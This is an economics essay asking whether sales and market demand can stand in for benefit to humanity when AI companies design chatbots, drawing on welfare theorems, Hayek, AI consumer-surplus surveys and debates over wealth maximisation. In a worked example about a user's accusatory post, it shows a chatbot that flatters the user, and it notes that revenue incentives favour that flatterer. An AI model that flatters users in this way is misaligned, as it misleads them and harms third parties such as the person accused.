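# Can market demand stand in for the benefit of humanity in AI design?

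## The claim that serving customers serves humanity

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that make AI models, the systems behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Both sell access to their models, to individuals by subscription and to businesses for programming, customer service and other uses. Both also say that they work for the benefit of humanity, and they often present this as the same activity, on the reasoning that people in general gain when a company builds what its customers value. The idea is much older than AI. It matters in this industry because someone has to decide how a model behaves towards its users, and OpenAI alone has 1.2 billion of them a week, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (2026). Whoever decides needs a way to tell better designs from worse ones, and sales are an obvious candidate.

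In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* that AI can help everyone achieve their goals, learn more and be happier, and "that society as a whole will benefit from this" (Altman, 2026). He concluded that OpenAI should build products that let users accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks", and should allow those users as much as it reasonably can. Anthropic made a similar claim in January 2026 in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses in training to shape its model's values and conduct. Anthropic wrote that Claude creates direct value for the people it deals with "and, in turn, for Anthropic and the world as a whole."

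Altman accepts a duty to minimise harm, including "potential corrosive societal effects", and Askell and colleagues do not want AI to help users in ways that create serious risks for the world. So the companies treat helping users as normally good for everyone else, with exceptions.

OpenAI used to describe its work differently. It began as a non-profit, and its tax filing for 2016 gave its goal as advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (Willison, *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, 2026). That phrase, which implies that the need to earn money could pull the work away from benefiting humanity, stayed in every filing through the one for 2023. In the filing for 2024, OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work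 people do) benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and approach changed "to serve the same goal". That may well be true, and the cut does not show that OpenAI now thinks earning money and benefiting humanity always coincide.

### What demand measures

Market demand is what people and organisations are able and willing to buy at given prices. It depends on each buyer's willingness to pay, which is the most money the buyer would give up for a product or an improvement to it. Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month, and Ana would pay up to $50 for it, Ben up to $25 and Chen up to $8. Ana and Ben subscribe and Chen does not, so the company takes in $40. Consumer surplus is willingness to pay minus the price paid, summed over buyers. Here it is $35, with $30 going to Ana and $5 to Ben.

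The company sees the $40 in revenue but not the $35 in consumer surplus, and the two can move in opposite directions. If it raises the price to $45, Ben leaves, Ana stays, revenue rises to $45 and consumer surplus drops to $5. A rival still charging $20 would prevent this, so the gap depends on competition. But even before considering anyone outside the market, what earns the most and what does customers the most good are different quantities.

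In December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's north star would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning future sales at their present value, so that a dollar soon counts for more than a dollar later. According to Constantin, he asked staff to weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, because those need "a second step" before they turn into revenue. But OpenAI's mission is to benefit humanity, so revenue is a proxy too, and it needs a second step to turn into benefit. Brockman evidently does not think revenue and benefit are identical, since he also told staff in the memo to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*, citing Bloomberg). Altman had likewise said in October that the mission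 would come before the share price (Dina 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

Staff can follow such advice only if they can tell when the mission and revenue diverge, which requires some way to judge how well the mission is being served. Public benefit is likely to be much harder to measure than profit, as Ortutay (2026) points out in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. This probably explains much of the appeal of using demand as a measure. Revenue can take the place of benefit without anyone arguing that the two are equal, because revenue figures come in every week and nobody knows how to calculate benefit.

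Humanity-wide benefit here means an improvement in the lives of people in general, including non-customers and future people. In the example, Chen buys nothing, so he adds nothing to revenue or consumer surplus, but a change that made his life better would count. Dee, who owns a café and has no interest in AI, counts too. If Ana uses her assistant to write fake reviews of Dee's café and Dee loses $60 of profit, consumer surplus is still $35 and revenue is still $40, because neither measure includes Dee's loss.

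Anthropic's legal form presupposes that these interests can diverge. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and with the interests of those its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as responsible AI development "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Directors would not need a duty to balance these interests if they never conflicted. Anthropic's chief executive agrees that they sometimes do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial pressure can set off a race to the bottom among AI companies and so make AI more dangerous.

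### Three versions of the argument

"Serving customers serves humanity" can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

The strongest version of the claim is that demand *measures* benefit. On this view, if customers would pay more for one design than for another, the first does more good, and a company needs no separate theory of what is good for humanity. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asserts this outright, but it has serious support, including a theorem about ideal markets. It is also the only version that would let a designer decide directly from sales data.

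A more modest reading is that the benefit to customers spreads to others. On this reading, demand may be a poor measure of the benefit to humanity, but what customers do with the product helps people who never bought it, such as patients who take a drug developed with it. Both companies describe how this might happen. Altman expects people with cheap and plentiful computing power to find new ways to generate value, above all through new science. Askell and colleagues imagine many copies of Claude working on their own, compressing decades of scientific progress into a few years and driving growth that lifts billions out of poverty.

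Even if all of this is true, it doesn't determine which product to build. Say customers value design A at 100 and design B at 90, while outsiders gain 10 from A and 60 from B. Both designs help outsiders, but customers will choose A, for a total benefit of 110, when B would have produced 150. Demand can guide design on this reading only if the benefit to outsiders rises with the benefit to customers, or at least doesn't fall much as it rises, which is a stronger claim than "society as a whole will benefit."

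The remaining reading is that revenue pays for a public mission. The product then matters mainly as a source of money, much as a bakery might use its profits to fund cancer research. Anthropic holds a view like this alongside the others, since it regards commercial success as central to its mission. On this reading, the product only has to sell and do no more harm than the mission does good, so the argument depends largely on what the company does with the money.

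Company statements shift between claiming that demand measures benefit to humanity and claiming that the income from it funds that benefit, sometimes within a sentence. When Askell and colleagues write that value for users becomes value "in turn, for Anthropic and the world", the world might gain through what users go on to do, or through what Anthropic does with its income. A study showing that users come to regret their subscriptions would weaken the first claim but barely affect the second, which could be tested by auditing how a company spends its profits.

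### The six premises

Getting from "customers will pay more for this design" to "this design is better for humanity" takes six premises.

1. *A dollar of willingness to pay stands for the same benefit whoever pays it.* Ana's $50 and Chen's $8 go into the sum as 50 and 8. If Ana earns ten times what Chen does, his $8 may reflect the greater need.

2. *The payer is also the user, and the firm earns more by serving that person better.* Often the money comes from an operator, a business or developer that builds a product on an AI company's model and offers it to users. Some of it comes from advertisers; OpenAI told reporters in December that its advertising business was growing fast. And even where payer and user are one person, a subscriber who would stay regardless gives the firm little reason to improve anything for her.

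3. *Customers know what they are getting.* Someone who asks a chatbot about tenancy law usually does so because he doesn't know tenancy law, which makes him a poor judge of the answer.

4. *What customers choose is what they would want on reflection.* Economists speak of revealed preference, meaning what a person's choices show that they want. Reflective preference is what the person would want for themselves after calm and informed thought. The premise is that the two match. It can fail even when customers are fully informed: a man may know exactly what three hours with a companion chatbot will be like, choose them, and wish the next day that he had slept.

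5. *The sale affects nobody outside it without compensating them.* Dee's lost $60 is an externality, an effect of a transaction on someone outside it that the price does not take into account. Had Ana or the company had to pay Dee for the damage, the cost would have shown up in what Ana was willing to buy or in what the company was willing to sell.

6. *Everyone who matters is in the market.* Dee suffers from a sale that took place. Chen's trouble is that no sale takes place, so no firm has a reason to build with him in mind. The same goes for speakers of a language with few paying customers, and it goes without exception for people who are not yet born.

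If the payer is the user, knows the product and would stand by the choice, a payment is good evidence that one person's life has gone better by that person's own standards. If a dollar is also worth the same to everyone, an analyst can add up these gains. And if sales have no uncompensated effects and nobody is left out of the market, the analyst needs to count only the customers' gains to measure the benefit to humanity.

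None of the six is exactly true of AI or of bread, but that alone is not a good reason to reject the argument. To stand in for benefit, demand only has to rank designs in roughly the right order. If demand understated the good done by every possible chatbot by a third, the best-selling chatbot would still be the one that did the most good. The argument is weaker if the error is larger for some designs than for others, because that can change the order.

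### One design decision under three yardsticks

A user has fallen out with her former business partner and drafted a public post accusing him of theft because two invoices are missing. She asks a chatbot whether the post is fair and how to make it stronger. The company that makes the chatbot could train it to respond in any of three ways. The chatbot could call the post fair and make it stronger, which would be sycophancy, an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It could point out that missing invoices do not prove theft and offer a draft that keeps to what she knows. Or it could refuse to help with accusations against a named private person.

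The figures below are invented. They give the dollar value of each reply to the user as she reads it, to the user after she has thought about libel law, and to the former partner.

| Reply | User, at the time | User, on reflection | Former partner | User on reflection plus partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | 5 | −20 | −100 | −120 |
| Push back | 3 | 10 | −15 | −5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

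A company that goes by what the user will pay at the time will build the flatterer, while one that goes by her reflective preference will build the model that pushes back. If the company also counts the partner, it will build a model that refuses, because even the careful draft leads strangers to suspect a man who may have done nothing, and on these numbers that harm outweighs the draft's value to the user. This last result depends heavily on the estimates. If the partner's loss from the careful draft is $5 instead of $15, pushing back is again the best option, and if accusations like this one are mostly true, the benefit to the readers they warn should be counted too. Somebody has to estimate the partner's loss and the readers' benefit, because sales figures don't include them. A company could also go by the operator's demand. An employer that offers the chatbot to its staff might want it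 to refuse too, but out of fear of a lawsuit rather than concern for the partner.

The companies do not choose the first column in their published principles. Askell and colleagues want Claude to avoid sycophancy and to give weight to the interests of third parties. They accept reliance on the model that the user "would endorse on reflection". They reject refusal as an easy way out, because they think unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'", and they consider moralising disrespectful. In the case of the angry post, these principles favour pushing back. Altman's principles are harder to apply here because he wants both very broad latitude for users and caution wherever the effects are uncertain.

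The first column still has an advantage, whatever principles the company states, because it affects the company's finances soonest. A pleased user renews within the month. If a lawyer's letter later leads her to cancel, the second column affects the company's finances too, though perhaps after the six months Brockman told OpenAI's staff to plan around. The partner's loss doesn't affect them unless he sues.

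## Why demand is a serious guide to benefit

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith wrote that a merchant who pursues his own interest "frequently" serves society "more effectually than when he really intends to promote it". Smith was arguing about import tariffs, and he claimed only a tendency. But a tendency would be enough for an AI company choosing between two chatbot designs, as long as profit pointed to the better design more often than the company's own idea of what is good for people.

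Smith also called consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production". The English economist William Hutt learned this view from his teacher Edwin Cannan and built on it in his idea of consumers' sovereignty, as Desmarais-Tremblay recounts in *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty*. In 1936 Hutt defined the consumer as sovereign when he has not handed over to political institutions, "for authoritarian use", the power he has through demanding goods or declining to.

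The definition concerns who controls production. Economists now usually add that consumers are the best judges of their own welfare, but Hutt didn't rely on that. He deplored the "appalling taste" of his day and thought people who value liberty must put up with it. Persky (1993), in *Retrospectives*, notes that Hutt paid only passing attention to welfare or efficiency and mainly argued that consumers' sovereignty keeps a society politically stable. Even so, Hutt thought economists could measure the achievements of production only by its "response to consumers' will" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2019). That is close to the claim that demand measures benefit, but Hutt was writing about what people want rather than what is good for them.

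### The first welfare theorem

An allocation specifies what every firm makes and what every person ends up with. A competitive equilibrium is an allocation and a set of prices at which each person has the best bundle of goods they can afford, each firm makes as much profit as it can, and total use of each good does not exceed the amount available. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

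Under the theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if four conditions hold. There must be a market for everything people care about. Buyers and sellers must take prices as given, because none of them is big enough to move a price. Everyone must know what they are buying. And whatever a person has, there must be some small change to it that they would prefer.

The University of Pittsburgh lecture notes *First Welfare Theorem* (2018) show why the theorem needs the last condition. Two people trade two goods, and each ends up with one unit of each good. One of them is equally content whatever he has. The other would be better off with all four units, and she could have them without making him worse off, so the equilibrium is inefficient. A person who has all the AI he can use still satisfies the condition if he would like something else, such as a better bicycle.

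The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that, compared with an equilibrium, some other allocation within the economy's means makes Ana better off and leaves nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ana's new bundle must cost more than her income, since otherwise she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their income. If Ben's cost less, then because he always wants more of something, he could have afforded a bundle he liked better than the one he chose, which is impossible because he chose the best one he could afford. So the new bundles together cost more than everyone's combined income.

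That income consists of the value of the resources people start with, including their labour, plus the profits of the firms they own. Write *p* for the equilibrium prices, *w* for the starting resources and *x* for everything people would consume under the new allocation. Write *y* for what firms would produce under it, net of what they use up, and *y\** for what they produce in equilibrium. With *p·x* meaning the value of *x* at prices *p*,

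*p·x* > *p·w* + *p·y\** ≥ *p·w* + *p·y*

The first inequality restates the result of the previous paragraph. The second holds because firms already make as much profit as they can. So the new allocation costs more than all the resources and output that would be available to supply it. But people can only consume what they start with and what firms make, so *x* cannot be worth more than *w* and *y* together, and the supposed improvement is impossible.

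The step "she would have bought it already" depends on most of the conditions. Ana must have known about the better bundle, and someone must have been selling everything in it. Her welfare must depend only on her own bundle, which rules out externalities. And no seller can have pushed up the price she faced.

AI companies don't meet the price-taking condition. Chen would pay up to $8 a month for an assistant, but the price is $20, so he doesn't buy it. If serving him costs the company $2 a month, selling to him at $5 would leave both better off and nobody worse off, so the outcome is not Pareto efficient. A free version reduces this inefficiency. But a company that charged each user only what that user costs to serve would never recover the cost of training the model, so the condition is unlikely to hold in this industry, however intense the competition.

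The theorem doesn't establish that an economy that nearly meets its conditions is nearly efficient. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that when information is imperfect or some markets are missing, the equilibrium is generally not efficient. They also showed that a government could in principle make everyone better off, even if it knew no more than the traders.

Even where the conditions hold, the conclusion is weak. Lecture notes from the University of Rome Tor Vergata (2025) describe efficiency as a minimal requirement that an economy not waste resources. An economy in which one person owns everything and the rest own nothing can be efficient. Similarly, Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, tell AI researchers that markets can bring people to an efficient state, but that there are many such states and markets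 mostly leave open which is preferable.

A defender of demand can answer with the second welfare theorem. Under further conditions, people can reach any Pareto efficient allocation through competitive markets if someone first transfers wealth between them in the right way. On this view, companies should build what sells, and governments should handle distribution through taxes. This division of labour makes sense where it is possible. But the theorem requires transfers that don't change anyone's behaviour, which no real tax system achieves, and no government can tax Ana in California to help Chen if Chen lives in another country.

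The theorem also compares whole economies, so it bears only indirectly on a designer's choice between design A and design B. In a competitive economy, an engineer's wage or a chip's price reflects what other buyers would pay to use that labor or chip for something else. So if a product sells for more than its inputs cost, its buyers value it more, in dollars, than anyone else would have valued what those inputs could otherwise have made. A company that ignores this could devote a great deal of talent to a worthy product when people would have preferred something else. A dollar may be worth more to a poor buyer than to a rich one, but the comparison is still a good reason to take sales seriously.

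### What a developer cannot know

The theorem assumes that people know what they are buying. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek instead based his argument for markets on how little anyone knows. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he held that economists had mistaken the problem. Finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if a single mind had all the facts about resources and preferences, but nobody does. Separate people hold scattered and often contradictory pieces of this knowledge, much of it knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is half empty.

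His example is tin. If someone finds a new use for tin, or a mine closes, the price rises and users of tin everywhere begin to economise. Some switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Tens of thousands of people move in the right direction, though hardly any of them know, or need to know, why the price rose. Computer chips work the same way. If they become scarce, a firm that runs a booking assistant for hairdressers will move to a smaller AI model without anyone having to judge how much hairdressers matter.

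This problem is extreme for a developer with a billion users. A midwife may want help turning her shift notes into a handover, and a man restoring an old tractor may want to decode a part number. A product manager in San Francisco is unlikely to think of either need. But both users know roughly what the help is worth compared with other uses of their money, and can subscribe or cancel accordingly without explaining why. An operator, such as a small firm that sells software to midwives, may also notice the need, build a tool on the developer's model, and buy more access if the tool becomes popular.

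An AI company could try to collect the facts about its users' circumstances itself instead of relying on demand. Hayek thought statistics were a poor substitute because they lump together things that differ in place, quality and other details, and those details may be what matters. An AI company is better placed than any planning board of 1945, since its users describe their circumstances to the product in their own words. But a transcript is much better evidence of what someone asked for than of what they would have given up to get it.

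It is less clear how far this works through prices. Tin has its own price, which changes all the time. A chatbot subscription covers everything the model does for a flat monthly fee, and many users pay nothing. If Ana cancels, the company learns that the whole package was no longer worth $20 to her, but not whether she was tired of flattery, annoyed by refusals or tempted by a rival. Hayek conceded that prices convey information less well as they become more rigid, although he added that sellers then adjust other terms of the contract.

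Hayek wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot". A company that trains one model for everybody and chooses its manner based on total revenue is in some ways closer to his central planner than to the trader with the half-empty ship. His argument supports letting users and operators adjust the model themselves more than it supports choosing a single default from sales figures. Altman wants users and operators to have roughly that latitude.

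Hayek also limited his claim to certain kinds of knowledge. He allowed that for scientific knowledge, a body of well-chosen experts might be in the best position. The midwife knows whether she needs a handover note, but she may not notice that the model has got a drug dose wrong. If she doesn't, the company can't learn of the error from her subscription.

### How much customers gain

In the past, the benefit of new technologies seems to have been much larger than the share sellers kept. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2004 estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators kept only about 3% of the benefit to society from the major new technologies of roughly 1950 to 2000. Most of the rest went to consumers.

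This is probably the best historical evidence that selling a useful new product does far more for other people than for the seller. It also gives a reason to doubt that earnings can rank products by how much good they do. The ranking would be perfect if every innovator kept exactly 3%, but Nordhaus's figure is an average. Suppose one product does $300 million of good and its maker keeps 10%, while another does $1 billion of good and its maker keeps 2%, perhaps because rivals can easily copy it. The first maker earns $30 million and the second $20 million. With shares this small, modest differences in how much a company can keep may matter more to its earnings than large differences in how much good it does.

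The first prominent estimate for AI came from the economists Collis and Brynjolfsson in *AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article. They estimated that Americans gained about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024 from generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images and the like. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes them comparing this with roughly $7 billion of US revenue from the generative AI products of OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), on the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes their calculation, which multiplies $98 a month by 82 million users and 12 months. The blog puts the total at a third of one percent of US GDP, somewhat less than its author expected.

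To estimate such monthly figures, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited American adults who use generative AI from an online panel. They asked each person whether they would give up access to all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot, for one month starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Plotting the share of people who refuse at each amount gives a curve, and the area under it up to $500 is the average compensation users would need. After discarding unreliable responses, they had answers from 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026.

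| Estimate | Average per user per month | Median per user per month | US users (millions) | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (newspaper article) | $98 | not given | 82 | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 99 | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115 | $172 billion |

The first two rows use the same average, so they differ only in the number of users. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest estimate, $183 billion for July 2026. The value per user fell slightly after March, so the total rose only because more people were using the tools.

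These surveys measure the least a person would accept to go without the tools, which is not the same as willingness to pay. Someone who gives up a $20 subscription also saves the $20, so, as Nguyen explains, the answer is already net of the price. But people usually demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it, and the amount they demand isn't limited by how much money they have. A survey that asked what users would pay might well produce a smaller total.

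The median user would give up every AI tool for a month for about $11, but the average is $124.50. Much of that gap comes from the 12% of respondents who turned down even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they contribute about $60 to the average, or nearly half. Only around one respondent in seven saw the $500 offer, so a large part of a $172 billion estimate depends on the answers of perhaps 30 or 40 people. If those people would also refuse $1,000, capping their value at $500 lowers the average by at least $60. But if they were making a point, or not thinking hard about a payment they would never receive, the average is too high.

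That payment was hypothetical, which is a problem for all surveys of this kind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list checks against people's actual choices as future work. They also leave out effects on other people, faster or slower scientific discovery, addiction, and the expertise that users gain or lose. Because they ask what it would take for one person to give up AI while everyone else keeps using it, some of the value they find may lie in not falling behind. A student might want $200 to give up AI for a month during exams and still prefer that nobody in the class had it.

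The comparison with revenue depends on what counts as revenue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use an estimate of $14.2 billion, which covers worldwide sales to consumers in 2025 but not sales to businesses. Using a much broader count, economists from the University of Virginia, Anthropic and the Bank of Canada put the whole US AI sector at about $250 billion that year, according to the newsletter Import AI. But the surveys also leave out gains to businesses that buy AI, so a full comparison would need larger numbers on both sides.

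Despite these doubts, it's hard to believe that American users gain little. Even at the median of $11.48, 115 million users would gain about $16 billion a year, and the median doesn't reflect how much the keenest users would lose. But a designer can't learn from the surveys which chatbot to build. They cover all AI tools at once, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The $172 billion estimate could be consistent with a version of ChatGPT that flattered people or with one that pushed back.

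### Who would decide instead

One reason to take demand seriously is that if customers don't decide what a chatbot is like, the decision could fall to a few executives and researchers at a handful of companies. They would be judging what is good for a billion people, most of whom live in other countries and had no say in appointing them.

Many people find this objectionable even if the judges are wise. The economist Abba Lerner recalled in 1972 that when he said as a child that he wanted something, a teacher told him, "You do not want that." He wrote that he would have minded less if she had told him he couldn't have it, or that it was wicked to want it. A chatbot treats a user in much the same way when it withholds what she asked for on the grounds that she doesn't really want it.

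Some evidence also suggests that other people choose badly for us. In an experiment by the economist Joel Waldfogel, people valued things they had bought for themselves about 18% more than gifts from friends and family, who presumably know them better than an AI company does. And when Mexico gave some poor villages cash and others food, the economist Jesse Cunha found no evidence that people given cash spent it on unhealthy products. But clothes and groceries are easier to judge than legal advice from a chatbot, so these results support trusting customers mainly where they can tell what they are getting.

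Customers can also correct mistakes. If a company makes its model too preachy, people leave, and someone has to explain the loss of customers. There is no comparable check on executives who are wrong about what is good for humanity. This check depends on customers being able to switch to a competitor, and Hutt thought it took a strong state to keep markets competitive.

Hutt and his contemporaries liked to compare buying with voting. The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises called capitalism a democracy in which "every penny represents a ballot paper", as Desmarais-Tremblay records. Hutt knew that this gives richer people more votes, but he replied that the goods poor people want often get cheaper to make as more people buy them, so poor buyers' numbers make up for their small budgets. Software fits this description fairly well, since most of the cost of a model comes before the first user.

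All this seems to me to show only that following demand is less bad than rule by executives, not that demand is right. That is still worth something, but executives who follow demand still have to decide how to measure it. They can go by what a user will pay today or by whether she is still a customer in two years, and they can count the employee who uses the chatbot or the employer who pays for it. In the case of the angry post about a former business partner, these choices led to different chatbots. An executive who makes such a choice is also judging what is good for people, even if he describes it as listening to customers.

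Hutt argued that consumers should be sovereign because liberty matters and because nobody else can be trusted with the power. On either ground, a company should give people what they ask for even when it does them no good. That position is respectable, but a company that holds it can't also cite its sales as evidence that people are better off. Hutt himself made an exception during the Second World War, when he accepted planning by national boards because he assumed that consumers most wanted to win the war, which none of them could buy. Someone who mainly wants AI development to go safely is in a similar position, since she can't buy that with a subscription.

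If demand is only the less bad guide, a company can follow it in general and overrule it where it is known to go wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company faces 100 design decisions. Following demand would lead to the better design in 80 of them, and following the executives' own judgment would do so in 60. Of the 20 decisions that demand gets wrong, 12 involve flattery. A company that follows demand but refuses to build AI that flatters users gets 92 right. But it has to recognise flattery accurately. If it also rejects 20 good, popular designs because it mistakes them for flattery, it gets only 72 right, which is worse for its users than following demand every time.

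## Willingness to pay and unequal incomes

Unequal incomes are one case where a company that otherwise follows demand may need to depart from it, because willingness to pay can be a poor measure of benefit. If Ana earns ten times as much as Chen, she might pay $50 for an AI assistant while he would pay only $8, but his $8 is as large a share of his income as $80 would be of hers. Counting their dollars equally, as the first premise does, could therefore misstate how much one benefits relative to the other by a factor of ten.

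### Why a richer person pays more for the same benefit

Economists use "utility" to mean how well off a person is, measured in arbitrary units. The marginal utility of income is the extra utility a person gets from one more dollar, and it usually falls as income rises. An extra $1,000 might let a poor family repair the car that gets them to work, while a rich family might hardly notice it.

Suppose a woman has income *y*, which gives her utility *u(y)*, and a new feature would add a small amount Δ*u*. The most she would pay for it, *W*, is the sum that leaves her exactly as well off with the feature as she was without it:

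*u(y − W)* + Δ*u* = *u(y)*

If *W* is small compared with her income, giving it up costs her about *W* times her marginal utility of income, *u′(y)*. That loss has to equal the gain from the feature, so

*W* ≈ Δ*u* / *u′(y)*

A designer who wants to do good needs to know Δ*u*. Sales are at best evidence of *W*, which can be large either because the feature helps the buyer a lot or because she is rich enough not to miss the money.

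Economists often assume that utility is the logarithm of income, so a 10% raise does a person the same amount of good at any income. Marginal utility is then 1/*y*, and *W* is roughly *y* × Δ*u*. Two people who would benefit equally from a feature would pay for it roughly in proportion to their incomes.

Suppose a company has enough engineers to build only one of two features. Feature A sorts out investment paperwork for people who earn $200,000 a year. Feature B answers spoken questions about crop disease for farmers who earn $2,000 a year. The figures are invented, and the payments follow from logarithmic utility.

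| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| People who would use it | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Income of each | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Utility gain for each | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Willingness to pay of each | about $200 | about $4 |
| Total willingness to pay | $199,900 | $79,900 |
| Total utility gain | 1 | 40 |

B produces 40 times as much utility as A, because each farmer gains twice as much as each investor and there are 20 times as many farmers. But people would pay 2.5 times as much in total for A, because a farmer has only a hundredth of an investor's income.

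A large number of buyers can make up for their small budgets, as Hutt argued, but here it would take just over 50,000 farmers to match 1,000 investors, even though each farmer gains more. The problem can be worse when a great deal is at stake. If feature B could also recognise a fatal illness, a farmer could offer at most his savings and whatever he could borrow, however much he wanted to live.

For many design decisions, though, unequal incomes don't change which design ranks higher. If investors and farmers would both benefit more from an accurate chatbot than from a flattering one, and both would pay more for it, then the accurate one ranks higher in both dollars and utility. The two rankings can differ only when richer and poorer people would gain from different designs. That is most likely when a company decides whom to build for, such as when it chooses which languages to support or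 whether a product has to run on a cheap phone.

### Comparing one person's gain with another's

The 40 to 1 result assumes that an analyst can measure everyone's utility in the same units and add it up. Many economists have rejected this assumption since the 1930s, when the British economist Lionel Robbins argued that there is no scientific way to compare one person's satisfaction with another's.

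Sales data can't settle the matter. If the investors felt everything 40 times as intensely as the farmers do, feature A would do as much good in total as feature B. But each investor would still pay only about $200, because she would also feel the loss of the money 40 times as intensely. So the same payments are consistent with any difference in how intensely the two groups feel things.

This is a weakness in the calculation, but it doesn't support adding up dollars instead. Adding up dollars also compares people, since it treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone. With logarithmic utility, that would be true in the example only if an investor felt everything 100 times as intensely as a farmer. It seems much more reasonable to assume that people with different incomes have roughly the same capacity to enjoy and suffer, although individuals vary. Someone who thinks comparisons between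 people are meaningless should distrust both totals.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks suggested a way to judge economic changes without comparing different people's well-being. A change passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off. If the company had planned to build B and switches to A, the investors gain something they value at $199,900 and the farmers lose something they value at $79,900. The investors could pay the farmers $79,900 and still be $120,000 ahead, so the switch passes.

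This would be a very good argument if the investors really paid. Suppose each investor gave up $100 and each farmer got $5. An investor would rather have feature A than $100, and a farmer would rather have $5 than feature B, so everyone would prefer A with the payments to B. But the test doesn't require anyone to pay. Without the payments, the farmers are worse off with A than they would have been with B, and it doesn't help them that the investors could have compensated them.

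The test also depends on who starts with the money. If the farmers earned $200,000 and the investors $2,000, and the features did each of them as much good as before, B would be ahead in dollars by about 4,000 to 1. The economists Glick and Lozada go further, arguing that every definition of an efficiency improvement in economics is biased towards wealthy people and firms, partly because of this dependence. As a claim about results, this is too broad, because a change that benefits poor people can pass the Kaldor-Hicks test if there are enough of them. But they do need to be more numerous, or to gain more, than rich people would.

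### Is wealth worth maximising?

Richard Posner, an American law professor who became a federal judge in 1981, thought that this kind of sum was a good moral guide as well as a convenient one. He argued that judges should aim to maximise wealth, meaning the total dollar value of everything in society, measured by what people would pay for each thing or, if they already own it, what they would accept to give it up. One of his reasons was that a person can't normally get rich in a market without offering other people something they want. Another was that a utilitarian, who wants to maximise total happiness, has to count a thief's pleasure in what he steals, whereas Posner would count the thief's desire only if he were willing and able to pay.

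Posner acknowledged this consequence in a 1979 article, using the example of a scarce and expensive growth hormone. A poor family can't afford it, and their child will be a dwarf without it. A rich family wants it to make a child of normal height a few inches taller. Posner accepted that the hormone would bring more happiness to the poor family but was more valuable, in his sense, to the rich one. His example has the same structure as the choice between features A and B, with one child on each side.

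The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, replied with an example. Derek is poor and ill, and a book is one of his few comforts, but he would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 for it on the off chance that he reads it one day. If somebody takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya without compensating Derek, society is $1 wealthier by Posner's measure. Dworkin thought society would be no better in any respect, so there would be no gain to weigh against the injustice to Derek.

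A defender of Posner can point out that a sale would also have transferred the book and left Derek with at least $2. And a company that builds feature A doesn't take away anything the farmers already had. So Dworkin's case is harsher than an ordinary product decision, but it still seems to refute the idea that a higher dollar total is an improvement in itself.

Dworkin allowed that wealth might be worth pursuing as a means to another goal, and that a society might even get further towards that goal by pursuing wealth than by pursuing the goal directly. But then defenders of pursuing wealth have to specify the goal and show that wealth advances it. Posner later moved in this direction, treating wealth maximisation as one useful tool among others and coming closer to utilitarianism. Similarly, an AI company that wants to benefit humanity can use dollars as a guide if it can show that they lead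 to better lives. When incomes are unequal, that depends on what happens to the dollars afterwards.

### Welfare weights

Governments face the same problem when they decide which road to build, and some of them handle it by counting a poor person's dollar for more. A welfare weight is the factor by which an analyst multiplies a gain in money to turn it into a common unit of welfare. The UK Treasury's method, set out in the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, its guidance on assessing public spending, is

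weight of a group = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

The analyst first adjusts incomes for household size, since a given income goes further for a single person than for a family of four. A group on the median income gets a weight of 1. A group on half the median gets 2^1.3, or about 2.5, so £100 for them counts as roughly £250.

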